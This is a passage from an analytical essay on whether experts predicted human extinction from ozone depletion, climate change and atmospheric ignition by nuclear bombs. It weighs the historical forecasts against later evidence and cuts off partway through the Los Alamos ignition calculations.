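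That figure applied to the air near busy flight routes. Johnston estimated a worldwide loss of 13 percent, give or take 10 percentage points, as he explained in *The Atmospheric Effects of Stratospheric Aircraft* (1991), a review for NASA that he wrote with Prather and Watson. Later accounts have made the warning sound worse. The National Science and Technology Medals Foundation says his 1971 paper suggested that supersonic aircraft could "annihilate" the ozone layer.

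Johnston wrote that ozone protects the ground from "blinding and lethal radiation", but he called the effects of this radiation on living things "quite outside my field of competence". He referred biologists to a study of snow blindness in rabbits, done to help design astronauts' helmets, which had measured how much ultraviolet light causes eye damage and temporary blindness. He also referred them to an experiment in which sea-level plants soon died under artificial ultraviolet light, while alpine plants survived. He asked biologists to work out how much harm a given loss of ozone would do, and did not estimate this himself.

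Brian Martin, who had studied the upper atmosphere, examined Johnston's assumptions one by one. In *The Bias of Science*, Martin (1979) concluded that each was defensible but that several tended to increase the predicted ozone loss. For example, Johnston assumed that exhaust would stay in the stratosphere for two years, although anything from one to two years was reasonable. He also assumed that most of it would spread above the aircraft's cruising height, where it would destroy more ozone.

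Martin found that a rival paper by Goldsmith and colleagues leaned the other way. They argued that aircraft would do little damage because the ozone layer had not visibly thinned after nuclear tests. Nuclear explosions also produce nitric oxide, as much as 5,000 tons per megaton by an estimate in Atomic Archive's *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War*. But the expected ozone loss from the tests was only about 4 percent at its peak, too small to distinguish from natural variation. Martin considered such leanings normal in science. A National Academy of Sciences panel found Johnston's conclusions credible, Science News reported in *SST and the Ozone Layer* (1972).

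### From loss to gain and back

Congress had already cancelled the American aircraft, but in the autumn of 1971 it set up a large research programme on the stratosphere. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California began calculating how a standard dose of nitrogen oxides would affect ozone, and they repeated the calculation whenever the understanding of the chemistry changed. Johnston reported their results in a 1981 talk, *The Nitrogen Oxides Controversy*, and in a later review of his career.

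| Date of calculation | Eventual effect on total ozone |
|---|---|
| 1972 | 33% loss |
| 1975 | 10% loss |
| 1977 to mid-1980 | Gain |
| 1981 | About 5% loss |
| 1982 to 1988 | About 10% loss |

The forecast could change direction because nitrogen oxides help to make ozone low in the atmosphere, as in city smog, but destroy it higher up. In 1974 Johnston and a student calculated that the switch happened at about 13 kilometres, well below the aircraft. Total ozone depends on the difference between the two effects, so a moderate change in either can turn a loss into a gain.

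In the late 1970s chemists remeasured the rates of several reactions with better methods. The new rates moved the calculated changeover above 20 kilometres, so the aircraft would fly where their exhaust made ozone. But the models of 1979 predicted much more nitric acid in the lower stratosphere than instruments found, a sign that something was wrong. In 1980 laboratories discovered that hydroxyl, a highly reactive fragment of water, reacted much faster with nitric acid and two other substances than anyone had thought. This brought the changeover back down, and the forecast was again for a loss of ozone.

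Johnston (1981) saw the record as the ordinary work of solving a hard problem, though he admitted that it might look like a "comedy of errors". He said nobody could yet prove a large fleet either safe or unsafe, and he expected a clear answer within ten years.

The answer took a little longer than Johnston had thought, and the calculated ozone loss turned out to be smaller. In 1991 his NASA review still put the loss from a newly proposed fleet with existing engines at about 15 percent. Scientists then added reactions on the surfaces of stratospheric particles to their models, and the calculated loss fell almost to zero. Johnston (2001), in *Harold Johnston Festschrift*, accepted this result for the design that NASA had studied most closely. NASA's final estimate for 500 of these aircraft, with much cleaner engines, was a 0.4 percent loss in the Northern Hemisphere. Even for engines of ordinary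 1990s design, seven modelling groups had calculated an average global loss of only 2.4 percent.

The sceptics have a good case about the early forecasts for aircraft, which were probably several times too high. For about three years, specialists did not know whether the exhaust would add ozone or remove it. But the forecasts were never tested, because nobody built a large fleet. Only 13 Concordes were flying in 1991, too few to affect the ozone layer as a whole.

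### Rowland, Molina and the CFCs

In 1972 Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, learned at a meeting that James Lovelock had detected a CFC in ordinary air. CFCs were popular in industry because they react with almost nothing. Scientists thought they were harmless and useful for tracing the movement of air. Rowland offered several projects to a newly arrived researcher, Mario Molina, who chose to find out what happened to CFCs in the air.

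The two men realised that CFCs last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere because nothing lower down breaks them apart. At that height they meet ultraviolet light which the ozone and oxygen below them would have blocked, and this light knocks chlorine atoms loose. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom (Cl) takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂) and chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a loose oxygen atom (O), which forms another molecule of ordinary oxygen and frees the chlorine atom to react with more ozone. The chlorine from one CFC molecule can destroy thousands of ozone molecules in this way.

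Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, who were studying exhaust from the planned Space Shuttle, had already described the same chlorine cycle at a conference in 1973, but the shuttle seemed unlikely to release much chlorine. CFCs were a far larger source. People also could not simply replenish the ozone layer. In *Pollution of the Stratosphere*, Johnston (1974) pointed out that stratospheric ozone weighed about 3.3 billion tons, roughly as much as all the coal, oil and gas the world burned in 1960.

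By December 1973 Rowland and Molina had checked their calculations and found no important mistake. Rowland's wife, Joan, used to ask him each day how the work was going, and he now replied, "Good, but it might be the end of the world." The story appears in a memoir published almost fifty years later, Finlayson-Pitts, Blake and Ravishankara's *F. Sherwood Rowland* (2022).

Even if the memoir quotes him exactly, his words are weak evidence that an expert predicted extinction. He said "might", he was talking to his wife, and he did not say how the world would end. A few weeks later, he and Molina sent the journal Nature a paper saying that the atmosphere could absorb only a limited amount of chlorine and that "important consequences may result". According to the memoir, scientists predicted consequences including skin cancer, cataracts and devastating effects on farming.

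Rowland did not use apocalyptic language with politicians either. Testimony from him, Molina, Cicerone and others helped bring about the 1978 American ban on CFCs in spray cans. At a hearing in June 1986, Senator John Chafee asked Rowland what he would do about CFCs if he were king. Rowland answered that he would first consult the queen, who was sitting behind him and had very sensible views on such things.

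Many chemists nevertheless thought he was an alarmist. He received few invitations to speak for almost ten years, and someone suggested he was a KGB agent. Yet the forecasts were fairly modest. The Livermore calculations of 1982 to 1988 gave an eventual ozone loss of about 5 percent if CFC emissions stayed at their 1974 level. Finlayson-Pitts and colleagues give a loss of 5 to 15 percent by 2050, outside the tropics and polar regions, if emissions grew to tens of times their 1970s level.

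The National Academy of Sciences supported the theory in a 1976 report, but for years nobody could show that the ozone layer was thinning. Ozone levels vary with the seasons, the weather and the sun's activity, so a small decline is hard to detect.

### The Antarctic ozone hole

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and colleagues reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. No model had predicted this. Modelers had assumed that the important reactions took place between gases, but in the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter much of the chemistry takes place on the surfaces of cloud particles.

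Most chlorine in the stratosphere is normally held in two fairly harmless compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. These react on the cloud particles and release chlorine in forms that attack ozone. The same particles trap nitrogen oxides as nitric acid. An expedition in 1987 confirmed that chlorine was responsible, and that year governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production.

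CFCs also destroyed ozone outside Antarctica. Johnston wrote that the worldwide loss turned out to be much larger than the models had calculated, even after scientists had added the reactions on particles. Adding those same reactions had reduced the forecast loss from aircraft almost to nothing. The specialists had therefore overstated the danger from aircraft and understated the danger from CFCs, so the aircraft forecasts alone don't prove that experts exaggerate.

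### How ozone loss harms people

Ozone absorbs nearly all the ultraviolet light in sunlight with wavelengths between 242 and 300 nanometres (billionths of a metre), but lets through more and more at longer wavelengths. DNA absorbs ultraviolet light most strongly at 265 nanometres and proteins at 285, and both absorb very little above 300. So most of the damage to cells comes from a narrow band just above 300, where some light gets through and cells are still slightly sensitive to it. If the ozone layer thins, more of this light reaches the ground, and the damage increases faster than the ozone declines.

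In 1974, Johnston published the following estimates of the effect, which came from a researcher named Urbach. They are for the United States, which then had about 200 million people.

| Long-term ozone loss | Extra cases of skin cancer per year |
|---|---|
| 5% | 42,000 |
| 10% | 88,000 |
| 20% | 200,000 |
| 40% | 536,000 |

An eightfold increase in ozone loss, from 5 to 40 percent, produces almost thirteen times as many extra cancers. 536,000 cases a year would be about one for every 370 Americans, and most skin cancers are not fatal. This would be serious and widespread harm, but it would not stop a country from functioning, let alone wipe out its people.

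Skin cancer was still the main worry when governments began to negotiate limits on CFCs. In November 1986, the New York Times covered a draft report from the US Environmental Protection Agency under the headline "U.S. Report Predicts Rise in Skin Cancer with Loss of Ozone", according to the source notes published as *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*.

### What extinction would have required

Ozone is much thinner over some inhabited places than others. Johnston's 1971 report contains averages from 27 weather stations, given as the thickness of the layer the ozone would form at ordinary pressure and 0 °C. The layer would be 2.5 millimetres thick at around 15 degrees of latitude, roughly that of Manila or Dakar, and 3.6 millimetres thick between 60 and 75 degrees, the latitudes of Helsinki and northern Norway. So people in Manila live under about 30 percent less ozone than people in Helsinki,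 and under a higher sun. If Helsinki lost 15 percent of its ozone, the top of the range forecast for 2050, it would still have more than Manila has now.

A 15 percent loss would still do harm. Fair-skinned people would get more cancers, and plants and animals in the north are not used to tropical sunlight. In the tropics, the same loss would bring more ultraviolet light than people there have ever lived with. But the comparison shows that the forecast losses were far too small to kill everyone.

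Destroying the whole layer would also be hard, because sunlight keeps making new ozone. Johnston found that once nitrogen oxides are plentiful, the amount of ozone is inversely proportional to the square root of their concentration. People would have to quadruple the nitrogen oxides in the stratosphere to halve the ozone, then multiply them by another 25 to reduce it to a tenth of the normal amount.

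Near the end of the 1971 report, he did call for studies of what would happen to plants, animals and people if the ozone shield shrank by various amounts "up to a full tenfold reduction". This was the closest he came in the report to raising the possibility of extinction, but he was asking for research, and his own calculations did not point to a tenfold loss. In 1974 he wrote that ozone is "vital to life on earth". That is true, but it is about having no ozone layer, and he was forecasting a thinner one. A reader who confused the two could easily think he had predicted doom. The "worldwide incineration" that the Irish Times column listed among past scares is even further from anything he wrote, since ultraviolet light damages cells but doesn't start fires.

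Ozone loss could most plausibly have caused mass death by damaging the food supply, because people can protect themselves from ultraviolet light with hats and sunscreen but cannot protect plankton. RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News, an environmental campaign newsletter, warned that phytoplankton, the plant-like plankton at the bottom of the ocean's food chains, were among the organisms most sensitive to ultraviolet light. It quoted a March 1988 New York Times editorial saying that damage to plankton "would quickly reverberate through ocean food chains". The newsletter added that the Earth would look the same but would be "deadly dangerous".

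A collapse of fisheries could cause terrible famines, especially in countries that depend on fish. But for everyone to starve, farming would also have to fail, on every continent and with every crop. The plant experiment that Johnston cited in 1971 gives some reason to doubt that it would. Ultraviolet light at wavelengths the ozone layer mostly blocks killed the plants from sea level, but the alpine plants survived it.

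## Climate change: serious harm, collapse and the claim of extinction

Climate scientists expect global warming to do serious harm, and a few expect it to cause societies to collapse. Very few have said it would kill everyone. Guy McPherson, the best-known academic who did, predicted that humans would be extinct by 2026.

People who fear that climate change will cause human extinction usually have one of four routes in mind. Heat could exceed what the human body can survive, harvests could fail, societies could break down and go to war, or a runaway greenhouse effect could boil away the oceans. How plausible each is depends on how hot the world gets.

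### How much warming to expect

By 2024 the world was about 1.3 °C warmer than before industrialisation. In October 2026 the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) estimated that current policies would lead to 2.8 °C of warming by 2100, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), published in November, gives 2.7 °C, with a range of 2.2 to 3.4 °C.

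When governments signed the Paris Agreement a decade ago, the world was heading for around 4 °C of warming, Dawn notes. Forecasts have since fallen, but progress has stalled. Climate Action Tracker's forecast stayed at 2.6 °C from 2021 to 2024, and emissions in 2025 were about the same as in 2024, Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports.

Temperatures could also rise further than expected because nobody knows exactly how sensitive the climate is. Scientists express this sensitivity as the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. The best estimate from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, is 3 °C. But there is an 18 percent chance that the true figure is above 4.5 °C, as Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Climate Endgame*, the best-known scientific paper on whether warming could end humanity.

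### Heat beyond human tolerance

People cool themselves by sweating, and sweat evaporates poorly in humid air. Scientists therefore measure dangerous heat by the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. In 2010 the climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber argued that nobody could survive a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C for many hours, even at rest in the shade. They calculated that some regions would begin to pass this limit at about 7 °C of global warming. At 11 to 12 °C, these regions would include where most people now live.

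The limit may be too high. In later experiments at Pennsylvania State University, healthy young volunteers began to overheat at wet-bulb temperatures of around 31 °C in humid air. Dangerous heat will also reach many people long before the world warms by 7 °C. Kemp and colleagues project that by 2070, if emissions and population growth are fairly high, about 2 billion people will live where the average annual temperature exceeds 29 °C. Only about 30 million do now, mostly in the Sahara and along the Persian Gulf.

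They also cite an IPCC finding that extreme heat and humidity could expose 50 to 75 percent of humanity to life-threatening conditions by 2100. Exposure means living through dangerous periods, so this is not a forecast of mass death. Camilo Mora and colleagues estimated in 2017 that 30 percent of people already experienced potentially deadly heat on at least 20 days a year. Some people exposed to such heat do die, and Climate Action Tracker puts the death toll in Europe in the summer of 2026 at more than 50,000.

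Heat alone could cause extinction only if people couldn't survive it anywhere, including in Patagonia, Siberia and the mountains of Ethiopia. By Sherwood and Huber's calculation, people could still live in large areas even after 12 °C of warming, more than four times the amount expected by 2100.

### Crop failure

Hot weather could ruin harvests in several major farming countries at once. Michelle Tigchelaar and colleagues (2018) calculated the chance that the four largest maize exporters would each lose more than 10 percent of their crop in the same year. It was 7 percent with 2 °C of warming and 86 percent with 4 °C. Kemp and colleagues use these figures, but they mistakenly say the four countries grow 87 percent of the world's maize, when that was their share of exports.

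Losses like these could push up prices and cause famine in countries that import their food. But the calculation assumes that nobody breeds more heat-tolerant maize, and even a 10 percent loss would leave 90 percent of the crop. Much of the world's maize goes to animal feed or fuel, and people could eat some of it instead.

Richards and colleagues (2023) made the largest estimate of deaths from hunger, calculating that about 6 billion people would starve by 2100 if the world warmed by 8 to 12 °C or more. A contributor to the online discussion *I think most climate scientists do not predict human extinction from warming* thinks this is far too high, because the calculation kept the area of farmland constant. As the tropics became too hot for farming, people would presumably try to plant more land in Canada and Russia, although soils there are often poor. Even 6 billion deaths would leave about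 2 billion of the people alive today.

### Conflict and social breakdown

Kemp and colleagues worry more about how societies would respond to warming than about the physical changes. For example, harvests could fail in several regions, and exporting countries could ban food exports to protect their own people. Prices could then rise elsewhere, weak governments fall, refugees cross borders, and neighbouring states begin to fight. The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 spread from country to country in a similar way. Researchers who study one hazard at a time could easily miss such a chain of events.

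As evidence, Kemp and colleagues map the areas likely to be extremely hot in 2070 against today's most unstable states, and the two overlap strikingly. The map also marks the capitals of nuclear-armed states and the laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs. But its stability ratings are from 2021, and they call the map a rough proxy. Such ratings can change a lot in 50 years, as South Korea's would have since 1970.

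Changes in climate have contributed to the fall of earlier societies, but these collapses were usually limited to one region, and some of the people survived or moved. In 2022 the IPCC judged that climate had influenced modern conflict relatively weakly compared with social and economic conditions. That judgement is based on evidence from about 1 °C of warming, so it may not hold at 3 °C.

As with Y2K, social breakdown alone would leave survivors. But warming could make an engineered plague or a nuclear war and nuclear winter more likely, or make it harder for people to recover from such a disaster. Kemp and colleagues call the second danger a "latent risk", because the damage from warming might be manageable until another disaster struck. Of the four routes, this one is the hardest both to rule out and to support with evidence.

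### A runaway greenhouse

Normally a warmer planet sends more heat into space, and this eventually stops the warming. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat. If the air became hot and humid enough, the heat escaping to space would reach a limit. A planet that absorbed more sunlight than that limit would keep warming until its oceans had evaporated, as probably happened on Venus. Nobody could survive that, so the question is whether people could start the process.

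Carbon dioxide emissions almost certainly can't cause a runaway greenhouse effect, in which the oceans would boil away. Colin Goldblatt and Andrew Watson reviewed the physics in 2012 and concluded that adding carbon dioxide was unlikely to start a full runaway "even in principle". They expect the Earth to undergo one in about 2 billion years, as the sun brightens. The Earth also avoided a runaway about 50 million years ago, when it was at least 10 °C warmer than before industrialisation.

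Yet James Hansen, one of the world's most prominent climate scientists, did warn of a runaway greenhouse. He was head of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies when he published *Storms of My Grandchildren* in 2009. He wrote that burning all the world's oil, gas and coal would bring a "substantial chance" of a runaway greenhouse, and that burning the tar sands and tar shale as well would make it "a dead certainty". This is a much better example for sceptics than McPherson's forecast, because Hansen was an expert on the link in question. His warning depended on burning all those fuels, which would take a very long time. In 2013 he and his colleagues calculated that Venus-like conditions were plausible only over billions of years, but they still concluded that burning all fossil fuels would make most of the planet uninhabitable.

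A smaller jump in temperature is harder to dismiss. In one simulation that Kemp and colleagues cite, the low clouds that shade much of the subtropical ocean broke up when carbon dioxide reached about 1,200 parts per million, nearly three times today's level. The loss of these clouds added about 8 °C of warming. Together with the earlier warming, this would bring the world close to the temperatures at which Sherwood and Huber found that most inhabited land would be deadly. Kemp and colleagues describe such effects as "largely speculative", and carbon dioxide would reach that concentration this century only if emissions grew far beyond what current policies imply.

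### What the IPCC projects

The IPCC published its latest full assessment between 2021 and 2023. None of its reports projects human extinction. The extinction risks they describe are for other species. At 3 °C of warming, 3 to 29 percent of the land species that researchers have assessed would probably face a very high risk of dying out.

The IPCC cites a projection of about 250,000 extra deaths a year by 2050 from heat, undernutrition, malaria and diarrhoeal disease, with moderate emissions. That is roughly one person in 30,000 each year, and more than half of the deaths would be in Africa. The IPCC also expects warming to put between 8 and 80 million more people at risk of hunger in 2050, depending mainly on assumptions about poverty and population. These are projections of serious harm, but they stop at mid-century and leave out wars and financial crises, so they don't measure the worst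 that could happen.

Some of the changes will last for thousands of years. The IPCC expects the sea to rise by 2 to 6 metres over the next 2,000 years if warming stops at 2 °C, and by 19 to 22 metres if it reaches 5 °C. That would flood many of the world's major cities, but slowly enough for people to leave them.

The IPCC's silence on human extinction is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the panel reviews published research and scientists have published very little on this question. The Senate committee that had no data pointing to a collapse from Y2K was also limited to what other people had studied.

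### "Climate Endgame" and its critics

Luke Kemp, then a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and ten colleagues asked in a paper whether climate change could cause worldwide societal collapse "or even eventual human extinction". They called the topic "dangerously underexplored" and wanted the IPCC to write a special report on catastrophic climate change.

Kemp and his co-authors did not forecast extinction. Kemp told the Associated Press that he thought anything close to it was "highly unlikely" over the next century because people are so resilient, but that even a 1 percent chance would be far too high. His co-author Tim Lenton compared the work with aircraft safety, saying that an aeroplane will almost certainly land safely, but only because engineers have studied how it might crash. He said the research might even rule out some of the worst scenarios, and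 then "we should all cheer up a bit". These remarks appear in Borenstein's *Chances of climate catastrophe are ignored, scientists say* (2022).

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) published the harshest reply, *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*. They agreed that scientists should study catastrophes but denied that such research was neglected. Very-high-emissions scenarios, now widely considered implausible, made up about half of the scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on climate impacts. Kemp and colleagues had based their own maps on a scenario with no climate policy and continued heavy reliance on coal in 2100. A more plausible high scenario gives 2.1 to 3.5 °C of warming. Burgess and colleagues cite economic studies that estimate the resulting damage at 2 to 15 percent of world output in 2100, when most countries would be more than twice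 as rich per person as they are now.

They also argued that exaggerated warnings can do harm. Fear of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s encouraged forced sterilisation in several countries and contributed to China's one-child policy.

In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues answered that their critics were confusing catastrophe with high temperatures, and that a moderate rise could still cause a disaster if societies were fragile or responded badly. They listed five layers of risk: emissions, the response of the Earth's systems, the impacts, the fragility of societies and the human response. They wrote that even if each layer had a 99 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, the overall chance of one would still be 5 percent.

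A member of the Y2K forum used the same arithmetic. It has the same weakness here, because it assumes that one bad layer is enough to cause a catastrophe. Extinction would probably require several things to go wrong in succession. If it took five steps, each with a 10 percent chance of following from the one before, the overall chance would be 1 in 100,000. Both calculations use invented numbers, and the huge gap between their answers shows how much depends on whether one failure is enough or several are needed.

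Kemp and colleagues' stronger argument is that the climate could respond to emissions more strongly than expected. Temperatures could then be similar to those in the worst scenarios even if people emit much less. They also think economic models are a poor guide to disasters, and they are probably right, because we can't learn much about a chain of failing states from a model built on moderate changes.

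Other critics were friendlier. In *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game* (2022), Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga feared that the proposed research would make climate change look unsolvable and discourage people from acting. Kemp and colleagues replied that there was no strong evidence for this, since studies comparing fearful with hopeful messages have had mixed results. In *Connecting disciplines and decades* (2022), the disaster researcher Ilan Kelman complained that *Climate Endgame* ignored decades of work on rare disasters and used the idea of climate "tipping points" uncritically. Kemp and colleagues pointed out in *Reply to Kelman* (2022) that few of those studies had considered human extinction.

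The IPCC did not adopt their proposal. The only special report it planned for its current round of assessments is about cities.

### How likely experts think extinction is

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and skilled forecasters estimated the risk of human extinction from several causes, including AI. The tournament had no questions about climate change. A commenter on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, quoted the organisers' explanation. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of 10 percent of humanity within five years, and expected the effects of warming to be too slow to meet that definition. Climate experts had also said in pilot interviews that they would put an "extremely low probability" on extinction.

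This is good evidence against the claim that climate experts generally predict the end of humanity. Pilot interviews are not a survey, however, and climate experts have no special knowledge of how a nuclear war might start over failing harvests. People who include such indirect effects have reached very different estimates:

| Who made the estimate | Chance | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
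| Good Judgment's superforecasters | 1 in 100 | Extinction by 2100, with climate change as a necessary cause |
| Toby Ord, philosopher | 1 in 1,000 | Existential catastrophe from climate change within a century |
| John Halstead, researcher | About 1 in 100,000 | Existential catastrophe through climate change's indirect effects |

Superforecasters are people with excellent forecasting records, mostly over short periods. For *Superforecasting long term risks and climate change*, they considered 22 questions and received comments from ten specialists, including Matthew Burgess. Their 1 percent estimate covers any human extinction that would not have happened without climate change, even if war caused most of the deaths. Most of them could see how climate change might lead to billions of deaths, but not how it would lead to extinction.

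Halstead wrote hundreds of pages examining how warming might cause extinction, and 19 experts checked the work. *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change* describes the danger he found as negligible. The highest estimate in the table is a thousand times the lowest, so none of the estimates is very reliable, but extinction is not the expected outcome under any of them.

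### The people who predicted it

McPherson, an emeritus professor of natural resources, ecology and evolutionary biology at the University of Arizona, made the clearest failed prediction. According to Eugene Weekly's *Radical Predictions* (2015), he told an audience in Oregon in June 2015 that mass deaths of people and other species could begin within 18 months, and that humanity had 10 to 20 years at best. On 24 November 2016 he told a New Zealand television programme that he couldn't imagine "a human on the planet in 10 years". In McPherson and Kanth's *On Imminent Human Extinction* (2018), he again predicted "no humans on Earth by 2026".

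The ten years ended on 24 November 2026, with more than eight billion people alive. McPherson thought it was too late for action to prevent extinction, so no one can say that action averted it. He had already changed the date at least once. The NZ Herald reported in 2016 that he used to expect extinction in about 2030.

McPherson knew a great deal about ecosystems, but his timetable depended on how fast the Arctic would warm. Radio Ecoshock traced his extinction date largely to a blog post by Malcolm Light. The programme's host, who has interviewed many climate scientists, had found no scientist publishing peer-reviewed papers who expected extinction within 25 years.

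James Lovelock was more eminent, a Fellow of the Royal Society whose CFC measurements had prompted Rowland's work on ozone. In January 2006 he wrote in The Independent that billions would die before the end of the century, and that "the few breeding pairs of people that survive" would live in the Arctic. He stated this prediction of near-extinction without conditions. In 2012 he told MSNBC that he had been alarmist and that the climate had not warmed as he had expected. He withdrew the forecast long before it could be fully tested.

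Roger Hallam, a former organic farmer who helped to found the protest group Extinction Rebellion, told the BBC in August 2019 that 6 billion people would die this century. He wrongly said that science predicted this, and climate scientists publicly corrected him. Hallam had studied civil disobedience at King's College London, but he had no expertise in climate or food. He also wasn't predicting extinction, since well over a billion people would have survived.

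A misquotation made such numbers seem more credible. In May 2019 The Guardian quoted Johan Rockström, an environmental scientist who later co-wrote "Climate Endgame", as doubting that a world 4 °C warmer could support a billion people. He had said he doubted it could support "eight billion people or maybe even half of that". The newspaper corrected the quotation six months later.

Some well-qualified people have predicted collapse or enormous loss of life. Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, a physicist who founded a leading climate institute in Potsdam, said in 2009 that a world 5 °C warmer could support fewer than a billion people. The climate scientist Andrew Weaver told the Associated Press in 2022 that he did not believe civilisation as we know it would survive the century, though "resilient humans" would. Jem Bendell, a British scholar of sustainability leadership, went further in a widely read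 2018 paper, describing collapse as inevitable and extinction as possible. *Pessimism and Optimism in the Debate on Climate Change* places him at the pessimistic extreme.

Sceptics can therefore quote experts who expected or feared collapse. The date Weaver gave is more than seventy years away, and Schellnhuber's warning applies only to a much hotter world, so neither has been proved wrong yet.

### How 2030 became the end of the world

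In October 2018 the IPCC published a report on how to limit warming to 1.5 °C. To do so with little or no overshoot, people would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 percent from their 2010 level by 2030, and to net zero by about 2050. The Guardian's headline was "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN".

The following January, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a newly elected member of Congress, said that the world would end in 12 years "if we don't address climate change". The 12 years had originally been a deadline for cutting emissions. She later said that only someone with the social intelligence of a sea sponge would take the remark literally.

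Scientists objected to the slogan too. Myles Allen, one of the report's authors, wrote in April 2019, "please stop saying something globally bad is going to happen in 2030". He explained that the IPCC had not found a sudden threshold at 1.5 °C. The damage increases with each fraction of a degree, and some had already begun.

Governments will almost certainly miss the IPCC's goal. UNEP announced in October 2026 that the chance to stay within 1.5 °C without a significant overshoot had gone. Carbon Brief reports that global emissions in 2030 will be only 5 to 8 percent lower than in 2025, even if countries keep all their current pledges. If humanity survives to 2031, that will refute the slogan but not the IPCC's report, which described what meeting a temperature target would require.

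Many people nevertheless came to expect something like the slogan. In a 2021 survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, 56 percent agreed that humanity was doomed. Harper (2024), in *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule*, recalls a student who assumed that a planetary catastrophe was coming soon and asked whether she would need to buy guns. In his experience, such fears had become common.

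### How well scientists predicted the temperature

Scientists have forecast temperature quite well, although the failed predictions of extinction are sometimes used as evidence against climate science in general. In 2019 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed, and found that ten matched.

A temperature projection combines an assumption about how much people will emit with a calculation of how the climate will respond. Climate scientists are experts only on the climate's response. When Hausfather and colleagues allowed for the difference between assumed and actual emissions, 14 of the 17 projections matched observations.

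Only a few scientists warned of cooling in the 1970s, although sceptics often reply that scientists predicted an ice age then. A later review of papers from 1965 to 1979 found 44 that pointed to warming and 7 that pointed to cooling. In 1971 Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider calculated that a fourfold increase in dust and other particles in the air might be enough to start an ice age, but Schneider soon found mistakes in the calculation and changed his mind.

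The middle scenario of Hansen's best-known projection, from 1988, gave about 50 percent more warming over the next three decades than the world experienced. Much of the error came from overestimating future levels of methane and CFCs, which also trap heat. The Montreal Protocol, which limits CFCs, was then only a year old. With the actual amounts of these gases, Hansen's model would have projected close to the observed warming.

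## Nuclear weapons and particle colliders: when experts did consider human extinction

Physicists have twice asked whether their own experiments could kill everyone, first with the atomic bomb and later with particle colliders. Both times they worked through the physics and decided that the experiments could not. They never reached such a clear answer about nuclear war. In 1955 and 1983, eminent scientists wrote that a large nuclear war might end the human race, and nobody has shown whether they were right.

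Some experts did take extinction by technology seriously. But their warnings are poor examples of failed predictions, because hardly any of these scientists said extinction would happen.

### The fear that a bomb would ignite the air

In the summer of 1942 a small group of physicists led by Robert Oppenheimer met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how to build nuclear weapons. Edward Teller pointed out that a bomb would produce greater heat than had ever occurred on Earth. An atomic bomb works by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei, but great heat can also cause fusion, in which light nuclei join together and release energy. If nitrogen nuclei in the air began to fuse, they might heat the surrounding air until its nitrogen fused too, and the reaction could spread around the world. The hydrogen in seawater might also fuse in this way.

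According to Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, Oppenheimer was worried enough to take a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton, and they talked it over at Compton's holiday home on a lake in Michigan. Compton later remembered thinking it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

The physicists began calculating at once. Hans Bethe, who went on to lead the theorists at Los Alamos, thought the chance of a fire was very low. According to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), Teller soon agreed that a runaway reaction was impossible and had seemed possible only because his assumptions were very pessimistic. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists had to rely on theory when they carried out the first bomb test, Trinity, in July 1945.

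Several stories about the odds are unreliable. After interviewing Compton, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that he had set a limit on the acceptable risk and that the calculated risk was slightly below it. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* gives the limit as three in a million, but Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives it as one in three million. Bethe later said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been "no chance whatever" of a fire.

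Jason Matheny, while director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), repeated an account that the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance as high as 10 percent. The figure may come from Fermi's offer to take bets on whether the bomb would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world, which his colleagues understood as a joke. Matheny also said that physicists did the reassuring calculations only after the test. That seems to be wrong, since Ord describes calculations in 1942, and Teller and his colleague Emil Konopinski apparently wrote a report on it in 1943.

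Still, when James Conant, the president of Harvard, watched the Trinity test, the flash was so bright and long that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

### Energy gained and energy lost

In August 1946 Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a secret Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, usually known as LA-602. They compared the rate at which burning air would gain energy from fusing nitrogen nuclei with the rate at which it would lose energy as radiation. The fire could spread only if the air gained energy faster than it lost it.

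Wherever they were unsure of the physics, they assumed the more dangerous possibility. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse in several ways. The most dangerous of the likely ones produces a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle, which is a helium nucleus, and releases 17.7 MeV. (An MeV, or million electronvolts, is a unit for the energy of single particles.) They assumed that every fusion released this much. In their most pessimistic version they also assumed that two nuclei fused whenever they touched. The energy gained per nitrogen nucleus each second is then:

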